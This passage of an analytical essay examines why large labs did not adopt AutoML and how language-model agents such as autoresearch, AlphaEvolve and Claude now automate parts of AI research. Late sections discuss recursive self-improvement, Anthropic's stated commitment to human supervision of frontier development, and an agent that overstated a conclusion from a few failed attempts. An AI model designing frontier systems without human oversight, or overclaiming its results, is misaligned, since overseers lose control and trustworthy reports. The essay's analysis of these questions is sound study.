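A lab also has reason not to sell its most valuable research tools. If a tool gave its models a lasting lead, selling access would help rivals catch up, and sales would have to be very large to make up for that. The tools on the market may be the ones labs lose least by sharing, so internal use, such as Google's long reliance on Vizier, is better evidence.

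Product sales are better evidence of which kinds of automation are useful. Google and DataRobot both found that customers needed help deploying and maintaining models as well as designing them. The move to Gemini also shows how quickly a company will abandon automated search when a general model can produce the same result without it.

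## Why large labs did not build on AutoML: three explanations

AutoML never became the main way to design large language models, even at Google, where much of it began. Google kept using its tuning service and its automated searches for models that run on phones or make recommendations. But as far as outsiders can tell, people chose the basic structure of the leading language models and designed most of the optimizers that trained them.

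Automating research may not have been worth much to large labs, the tools may have been too weak to do it, or the labs may have earned more by using the same chips to train larger models. More than one of these explanations can be true, so the dispute is about which mattered most.

### Was automation worth too little?

If incentives were weak, a better design must have brought a lab little profit, either because it saved little or because rivals soon copied it. The lab must also have had little to gain from automating its researchers' work.

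The cost of researchers makes that second premise doubtful. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the full cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of it, or 19 to 33% excluding the value of their shares in the company. The estimates are rough because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time each contributor spent on the model.

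Google also put a lot of computing into automation early on. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* measures the computing behind well-known results in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Zoph and Le's first architecture search used 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days, while training the first Transformer took 0.089. The search therefore used about 250 to 350 times as much computing as training the Transformer, the hand-made design that now underlies nearly all language models.

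Google and Meta kept using automated search for years in phones, advertising and recommendations, where they could measure the savings. If incentives were weak, this would be harder to explain than a single search, which a research group might run just out of curiosity.

Companies also pay very large sums for people who can design better models. In 2024 Google spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that licensed technology from the start-up Character.AI and brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, along with part of the start-up's team. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Shazeer left in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Google got much more from the deal than one person's ideas about architecture, but if good designs are worth even a small part of $2.7 billion, a tool that reliably found them would be valuable.

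### Were the tools too weak?

One explanation is that AutoML tools were weak. People designed the search spaces, so a search could find little beyond variations on what they already knew. Improvements found in small experiments also often disappeared when applied to large models.

Small experiments were hard to avoid. *Automated Deep Learning* lists architecture searches from 2015 to 2020, and nearly all of them used a shortcut, such as a smaller model, shorter training or shared weights.

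Sometimes simple arithmetic explains why a gain disappears. In a Transformer, each token looks back at earlier tokens, and a design called sparse attention saves computing by skipping some of them. By a formula in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, this looking back takes up the following share of the arithmetic:

$$\frac{n}{12d + n}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the text in tokens and $d$ is the width of the network. For 2,048 tokens, the share is 18% in a network 768 units wide, but 1.4% in one 12,288 units wide, the width of GPT-3. Halving this cost would therefore save 9% in the small model and 0.7% in the large one. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), which describes design tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, gives this reason for using full attention in a model with over 100 billion.

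Other gains disappear for reasons that are harder to predict. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained the ordinary Transformer and the Evolved Transformer, which Google had found by search, at five sizes:

| Size | Loss, Transformer | Loss, Evolved | SuperGLUE, Transformer | SuperGLUE, Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
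| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer, the searched design, did slightly better on the language test at the two smallest sizes and worse at the other three. Its largest version had fewer parameters than the model it was compared with but did 12% more arithmetic. Some of the differences in test scores may be noise. Narang and colleagues, using much the same code, had found the Evolved Transformer two points ahead on the same test at the base size.

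The score used to rank candidates can also be misleading. Most searches for language models use loss or perplexity. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, two changes to attention raised the loss by only 2.4% and 3.0%, but lowered average accuracy on 12 tests by 16 and 6 percentage points.

A search on small models can also miss good ideas. One of the eight researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) said that some methods used in the largest models had never worked on small ones. All eight described coding and debugging as important and time-consuming. AutoML did very little of either, so even a perfect architecture search would have left most of their work unchanged.

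However, human designs often fail at scale too. Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary Transformer improved most with size, and people had designed every alternative they tested except the Evolved Transformer. Narang and colleagues suggest that the original Transformer may have been nearly perfect, which would leave little room for improvement by either people or automated search. Primer, which was also found by search, is the hardest case for the weak-tools explanation. Its compute savings grew with model size in its developers' tests, but the leading labs still didn't adopt the whole design.

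### Did larger models pay better?

The third explanation assumes that chips were scarce, so that using them for a search left fewer for training. It also assumes that a larger training run improved a model more, and more reliably, than a better design did.

Companies chose to train larger models. When OpenAI announced the first GPT in 2018, it reported using 0.96 petaflop/s-days of compute to train it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports the training compute for GPT-3 and some earlier models, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports it for Google's PaLM.

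| Model | Year | Training computing, in petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 0.96 |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 6.2 |
| T5, largest version | 2019 | 382 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3,640 |
| PaLM | 2022 | About 28,900 |

That is a 30,000-fold increase in four years, though it overstates how much total budgets grew. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the computing for large models of all kinds doubled about every ten months, which is roughly a 30-fold increase over four years. It also cites an estimate that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much computing as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Much of the increase for language models therefore came from giving them the kind of budget that had previously gone to other projects.

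OpenAI already favoured scale over search in its announcement. The team had done "very little tuning" and saw plenty of room for improvement from more computing and data. By 2022 this was a common view of the whole field. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *AI and Compute* said that the newest record-setting model usually had a larger network and more computing power but no new concept. *Rethink the Future of AutoML*, an essay by a researcher in the field, asks whether adding training data is more effective than using computing power to find better architectures.

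#### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave this view a mathematical form in January 2020. They trained Transformers of many sizes and found that the loss fell along smooth curves:

$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L(D) \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L(C) \propto C^{-0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the amount of compute. Each formula holds when the other inputs aren't the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and doubling the compute cuts it by 3.4%.

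"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that performance "depends strongly on scale, weakly on model shape". Varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had little effect on the loss. For example, a wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48.

But by the formula relating loss to computing, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 84% more computing. A search that gained even a third of that would be valuable on a large training run. The result is more discouraging for search if people had already found a nearly ideal shape, since a search couldn't gain much by changing it.

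The same formula shows when scale is a better use of chips than search. Suppose that in 2018 a lab had 31 petaflop/s-days, the compute used by the first architecture search, to improve a model like the first GPT. Using it all for training would reduce the loss by about 16%, if the lab had enough text, while using it for a search that found a design 1.4 times as efficient would reduce the loss by only 1.7%.

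For GPT-3, the comparison is reversed. An extra 31 petaflop/s-days of training would lower the loss by 0.04%, while a design 1.4 times as efficient would still lower it by 1.7%. So the appeal of larger models can explain why labs neglected search in 2018, but by 2020 a search of that size would have been a much better use of the compute. To explain why labs still didn't run one, we have to add that they doubted its gains would carry over to a large model, which is the weak-tools explanation.

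#### Chinchilla, a search that paid

Labs had good reason to be cautious about large models, because they could usually afford to train each one only once. GPT-3's developers discovered that a bug had left some test passages in the model's training data, but retraining would have cost too much.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to use most of any extra computing to train larger models. They recommended that a lab with ten times as much computing make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

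Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results in three ways. One was this formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the amount of text grows. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to be trained on less text. All three fits implied that a lab with ten times as much computing should increase model size and the amount of text about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each.

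To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects, it scored more than 7 points higher. It also needed much less computing to run.

Kaplan and colleagues were wrong partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of its length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small. Small experiments can therefore mislead human researchers as easily as they can mislead a search program.

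Chinchilla is strong evidence against the idea that labs were better off using all their computing to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues ran hundreds of trials to choose a design, much as an AutoML program would, and got a better model for the same amount of training computing. They planned the trials and worked out the scaling formula themselves, so the process was not fully automated. But labs were clearly willing to use computing for experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a large model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run.

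### Where AutoML researchers went

Some of the best-known AutoML researchers later moved to language models. Barret Zoph joined Google Brain in 2016 and worked on architecture search, then went to OpenAI in August 2022 and managed post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Luke Metz, who led the work on the learned optimizer VeLO, also moved to OpenAI. Both later helped found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, then returned to OpenAI in January 2026, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. Google rehired Zoph in August 2026 for expertise in post-training, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力 Gemini 研发*.

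These researchers' moves are consistent with all three explanations, so they don't show that the researchers had given up on AutoML. Researchers would leave if companies didn't want automation, if the tools didn't work, or if language models offered better pay and more computing power. Shazeer, who is famous for designing models by hand, changed employers just as readily. We also can't infer much from two prominent examples about the hundreds of other people who worked on AutoML.

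A job title also doesn't show what someone works on. A researcher on a language-model team might even be automating parts of the team's work. Zoph's first architecture search used reinforcement learning, which is also central to post-training, so the skills carried over.

### When labs stop publishing

A lab that stops publishing about a tool may still be using it. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI noted that some researchers couldn't publicly reveal how much computing they had used, and that training on the scale of AlphaGo Zero "may already be happening in a production context".

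The more open labs are about their methods, the stronger the evidence silence provides that a lab doesn't use architecture search for its main models. Suppose labs that do use it publish the fact 90% of the time. A lab that doesn't use it is then ten times as likely to be silent as one that does. If labs publish the fact only 20% of the time, a lab that doesn't use it is 1.25 times as likely to be silent, so silence is almost no evidence.

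Models with public weights provide a little evidence of whether a lab used automated search, because anyone can inspect their architecture. An unusual architecture might suggest a search. An ordinary one doesn't rule it out, because a program could have chosen the number of layers or the learning rate and the finished model would look the same.

### How far the record shifts the odds

Suppose someone starts out thinking that weak incentives and weak tools are equally likely to be the main reason labs didn't build on AutoML. Suppose also that weak incentives would produce a record like the one we see 80% of the time, and weak tools 70% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of those two probabilities:

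$$\frac{P(\text{incentives} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{tools} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.8}{0.7} = \frac{8}{7}$$

The probability that weak incentives explain the record rises only from 50% to 53%. A third possible explanation is the appeal of larger models. If all three explanations start out equally likely and this one has a 75% chance of producing the same record, the probabilities become 36% for weak incentives, 31% for weak tools and 33% for larger models.

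The record contains many cases, but they aren't independent. Many involve Google, often the same few researchers, and all the labs faced the same rising training budgets. Ten independent cases that each favoured weak incentives by 8 to 7 would together give odds of nearly 4 to 1, but the odds from these cases can't simply be multiplied.

Other numbers could also be reasonable. Google's heavy use of Vizier, for example, is more surprising if incentives were weak than if the tools merely had limits. Someone who gave that more weight might put the probabilities at 60% under weak incentives and 70% under weak tools, which would shift the odds to 7 to 6 in favour of weak tools.

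### What should happen when the tools improve

The explanations differ much more in what they predict about better tools:

| Main reason labs held back | When stronger tools arrive | Who should spend more first |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | Spending on automated research stays low | No one in particular |
| Weak tools | Spending rises quickly as the tools improve | Any company whose researchers do work that the tools can now do |
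| Larger models paid better | Spending rises once a tool makes large computing budgets more productive | The labs with the most computing |

The same percentage saving is worth more as a company's computing bill grows. So even if weak incentives explain why large labs did not build on AutoML, their spending on automating AI research should stay low only if incentives were weak for a reason that growth doesn't remove, such as rivals copying every improvement. If that spending rises sharply, incentives are clearly no longer weak, though they might have been in 2018.

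If larger models were the main attraction, large labs should prefer tools that make training more efficient to tools that only save researchers' time, unless the researchers can use that time to get more out of the chips. A tool that makes training 1.4 times as efficient is like having 40% more chips, so it is worth most to the labs with the largest budgets.

If the new tools save both labour and computing, it will be difficult to tell whether large labs did not build on AutoML because the tools were weak or because larger models were more appealing. Both explanations would then predict a rapid rise in the new tools' use at the largest labs. Companies with few chips offer a better test. If the old tools were simply too weak, those companies should also start paying for good ones.

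## Language-model agents that run AI experiments

The newer tools for automating AI research are agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results. Like an architecture search, an agent that improves training code proposes a change, runs an experiment and uses the score to decide what to try next. But the agent writes its changes as code, so nobody has to list the allowed designs in advance.

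### Edit, train, score, keep or discard

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a small public example called autoresearch. It has three main files. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes. The agent then repeats a cycle, as Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch*:

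1. The agent reads the training code and the earlier results, then edits the code.
2. The new code trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip.
3. The fixed scoring program tests the model on text that it has not seen.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version.

The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Giving every experiment the same amount of time allows a fair comparison between very different changes. A larger model, for example, may learn more from each step but completes fewer steps in five minutes. But the best design under this limit on one chip may not be the best on another.

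An architecture search like NASNet's picks from a list of operations, and a hyperparameter tuner changes numerical settings. The agent can do both and can also write a new kind of layer, alter the optimizer's formula or delete code that isn't helping.

Some earlier searches were almost as open-ended. Primer's search could rewrite the Transformer's code, and AutoML-Zero's started from basic mathematical operations. But both made changes at random, and most programs produced that way are useless.

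A good language model makes far fewer useless changes. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in Karpathy's setup. Code written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran out of memory in only 5% of trials. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, 87 to 94% of trials failed, mostly because the code crashed. An open search space is therefore practical only with a capable model, which nobody had in 2018.

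People still choose the data, the score and the time limit. An agent working under Karpathy's rules can't fix mistakes in the data, because it isn't allowed to change the file that prepares the data.

### Is this just AutoML again?

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent Karpathy ran for two days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, these changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The Muon optimizer gave a bigger speed-up on small models, but Karpathy's starting code already used it, so the agent's 11% was in addition to Muon's gain.

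Muon's advantage shrank as models grew, and the gains the agent found might too. Karpathy proposes having many agents tune small models, then testing the most promising ideas on increasingly large ones. This would catch gains that disappear with scale, but the larger tests would use most of the computing power.

Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had merely rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The criticism would be fair if agents mostly tuned hyperparameters. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) notes that an agent that does only that offers little beyond a classical tuner.

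Ferreira and colleagues tested agents against classical tuners. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one chip and repeated every search three times. A program extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's code, such as network depth and several learning rates, and the researchers chose the range for each. Most methods could change only those settings, but one kind of agent could rewrite the whole training file.

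| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary tuner | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| TPE, a Bayesian tuner | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 |
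| Centaur, CMA-ES combined with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The agent using Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 settings. It tried a narrow range of values and barely improved on the starting code. Letting it edit the code helped a lot, and using a stronger model helped further.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the Opus agent fell short of the best tuner, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the usual variation between repeats, so the result is effectively a tie. The comparison favors the agent in one respect, because the 24 hours exclude the time the language model spent writing code, which also costs money. But five-minute experiments suit a classical tuner, which needs many results to learn from and got over 300, and the agents had no internet access, unlike Karpathy's.

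The best method, Centaur, combined the two approaches. CMA-ES keeps track of a promising region of settings and moves it as results come in. In 30% of trials, Centaur shows the language model this region and the recent results, and lets it override CMA-ES's next choice. In one trial, CMA-ES had chosen batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed these to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the chip better, and switched to a type of attention that uses less memory. That trial got the best score in that search so far.

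Centaur with Opus improved the starting code about 20% more than TPE did. But when Qwen made 80% of the choices instead of 30%, the score worsened to 0.9902, behind CMA-ES alone. Language models seem to contribute useful knowledge of Transformers and chips, while a classical tuner is better at keeping track of hundreds of results.

The old tools remain competitive with the agent at adjusting numerical settings. The agent's advantage should come from changes that nobody listed as settings, but there may be few such changes to make in one small model with about 50 million parameters.

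### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

Google began using a more elaborate loop before Karpathy's. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves programs by evolution. An engineer supplies a working program, usually a simple one, and an evaluator that runs and scores new versions. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt with an explanation of the problem. Two Gemini models then suggest changes to the code, a faster one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that produces fewer but better ideas. The evaluator scores the new programs, and AlphaEvolve adds the best to the database for later rounds.

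This resembles the evolutionary search behind AmoebaNet, with a language model in place of random mutation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the two main parts as a generator and an evaluator, and the user typically provides the evaluator.

An evolutionary search can get stuck if every program in the database descends from the same early success. AlphaEvolve has two standard remedies, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). It can divide the programs into "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately, and it can use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if some types score worse overall.

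Google DeepMind reported these savings when it announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide, on average |
| A kernel (a small, heavily used program) for multiplying matrices in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
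| A kernel for FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention | Up to 32.5% faster |

The scheduling rule deals with "stranded" machines, according to VentureBeat. A machine is stranded when, for example, it can't accept another job because it has run out of memory, even though its processor is half idle. A better rule fits jobs together so that this happens less often. Google had used the new rule for over a year before announcing it, which is good evidence that it works.

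The 0.7% saving applies to everything Google runs, so $D$ in the earlier net-return formula is the company's whole computing bill. If that bill were $10 billion a year, the rule would save $70 million a year, and even a search that cost $1 million would pay for itself within a week.

The 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time to begin with. Still, 1% of a $100 million training run is $1 million, and Google can use the faster kernel again in later runs. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

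AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model family it runs on. This reduces the computing needed to train Gemini but doesn't make Gemini better at finding the next improvement. The gain compounds only if Google uses the saved computing to build a stronger model.

These searches avoided the problem that held back Primer, as did Google's earlier search for ways to divide training among its chips. A faster kernel should produce the same outputs as the old one, so engineers can check and time it without risking a large training run on it.

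Google kept expanding its use of AlphaEvolve. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update with the same main title, described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. This continued use across several kinds of work contrasts clearly with the Evolved Transformer, which Google found by search but had little reason to adopt.

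Writing the evaluator is often the hard part for people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research and spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led it to valid solutions. Experts have to put more of their knowledge into the score with AlphaEvolve than with AutoML, where much of it goes into the search space.

### Three experiments at Anthropic

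Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports three experiments, ranging from a precisely defined task to one that requires something closer to a researcher's judgement.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

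The figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training, where engineers have already removed most of the waste. AlphaEvolve's 23% on a Gemini kernel is a better guide to how much faster such optimized code can still get. But every model and the human started from the same code, so the test is strong evidence that Claude improved greatly at this kind of task within a year.

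The second experiment was about a problem in AI safety: can a weak model supervise a stronger one? The floor is the weak model's own score on a task, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. Researchers try to get the strong model close to its ceiling using only the weak model's labels, and measure the share of the gap they recover:

$$\text{Gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

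Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week, while Claude agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the humans would score 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

The agents also worked perhaps ten times as long as the two people, for a total of 800 hours. They used about $18,000 of computing, which is still cheap compared with paying researchers for the same number of hours.

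But the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", so its commercial value is uncertain. As with the Evolved Transformer, the search found something that worked well where it was scored and less well elsewhere. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents had a measure of progress after every experiment.

The third experiment tested how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

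These moments favour the model, because Anthropic picked them knowing that the researcher had made a poor choice. In another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every moment were one of these two kinds, a model with those win rates would beat researchers overall only if the researchers chose poorly more than two thirds of the time. The 64% win rate is based on 129 moments, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points even if the judge is reliable. The experiment suggests that Claude can help a researcher who is stuck, but not that it has better judgement than researchers do.

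### When there is no score to improve

Autoresearch, AlphaEvolve and the first two Anthropic experiments all gave the agent a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without such a target. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They then asked one of each paper's authors to review what the agent wrote.

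For each of two research questions, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and a separate budget for chips. The first question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The second was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, learned to handle.

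The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The research was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The reviewers liked some of the first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, but the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too quickly. The agent working on personalities had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5.

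The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, enough to start again, but it decided to argue that the detector couldn't exist and spent the remaining days supporting that claim. Its reviewer called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviews raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never changed their basic approach. Both stopped with more than half their language-model budget unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the failure.

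Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have affected how they designed the study. The agents had to submit a paper, so they had no way to report failure.

A second test on the TabPFN question makes the result more convincing, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, made most of the same mistakes. It did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea.

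Later results support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

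How much this weakness matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs like the Transformer are years apart and that most progress is incremental, with researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are already good at much of this incremental work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the leading companies depend on open-ended research.

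The history of AutoML supports both sides. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a better training recipe improved results more than a better architecture did, and an agent could plausibly find such a recipe by trial and error. But μTransfer came from a theory of why the best learning rate changes with a network's width, and no one could have found it by keeping whichever small edit improved the score.

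Agents may greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

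### Customers pay for most of the tool

The economics of agents also differ from those of AutoML. VeLO's meta-training produced an optimizer and nothing else, so the whole cost had to come back through cheaper training. A language model that can write code is a product. If $R$ is the profit from selling it, before development costs, a company gains from building it when:

$$g \cdot D + m \cdot T + R > K + E$$

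The first two terms are the tool's value in the company's own research, and $K + E$ is now the cost of developing it. If $R$ alone is larger than $K + E$, the company will build the tool even if it has no interest in automating its research.

Suppose a company spends $500 million developing a coding agent and earns $800 million from customers. Its researchers can use the same agent to save $20 million, at an extra cost of $5 million for chips. If the agent were used only for research, the company would lose $485 million, so it would have no commercial reason to build it. But once the agent exists, using it for research adds $15 million to profits.

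Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fits this description. Anthropic sells it and uses it for its own research, including the sessions in the next-step experiment. When Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude was writing a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase. By May 2026 it was writing over 80%.

Autoresearch is an even clearer example of how little the extra step can require. The training code is about 630 lines long, and Karpathy didn't train a special model for the project. The user opens Claude, OpenAI's Codex or another commercial agent and tells it to read the instructions.

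AlphaEvolve began as research, but in July Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that any Google Cloud customer could use it. Customers must supply a starting program and an evaluator, much as Google's own engineers do. The payments company Klarna reports that AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. That report comes from Google's marketing, which doesn't include how efficient the original pipeline was. Unlike the old architecture search service, AlphaEvolve isn't limited to neural networks, so Google can spread the cost over a much larger market. Its listed users include a chemical company, a warehouse operator and a game studio.

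Sharing the cost has limits. The experiments still use chips that a company with a limited supply could rent to customers instead. Rivals can also buy the same agent, so it gives its maker less of a lead than a secret tool would. A company can respond by selling a weaker version. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model could do in frontier AI research. The reason could be safety, competition or both, but the limit means customers don't always get the same research tool as the company.

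Customers may also pay for only some of the skills a research agent needs. They want working code, and companies can train a model to write it by using software to check whether the code works. It is harder to train a model to judge whether a research direction is worth another month, and far fewer customers need that skill.

Spending on coding agents is an ambiguous sign of how much companies want to automate AI research, because sales of the agents could justify most of it. Spending to improve agents' research judgement, or on chips for agents to run experiments that no customer ordered, would be much better evidence.

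## What AI companies now spend on automating their research

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to tell investors how it uses its own models. The resulting filings, which include goals, spending and results, are probably the most detailed public account of what an AI company puts into automating its research. A company can announce a goal while spending almost nothing, so its spending is better evidence of how much it wants automated research.

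### Targets and plans

In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI's internal targets were to have an automated research intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely. "Intern" is vague enough to fit many systems, but 200,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost about $3.5 billion a year.

Anthropic filed its first public prospectus on 26 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do so. In the earlier net-return formula, this claim concerns $m \cdot T$, the profit from being ahead. By contrast, Google promoted AutoML in 2017 mainly because it hoped to sell the tools to companies without experts.

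In an amendment filed on 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely on its own without effective human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. It was also considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, to keep people in control of frontier development. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026) translates these passages into Chinese.

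Strictly, closing the loop means automating every step, which conflicts with this promise. The two are compatible only if "closing the loop" is used more loosely to mean that AI does the research while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. That would put Anthropic in the middle of Chen, Wang and Qu's scale, where AutoML already was, though with far more of the work automated.

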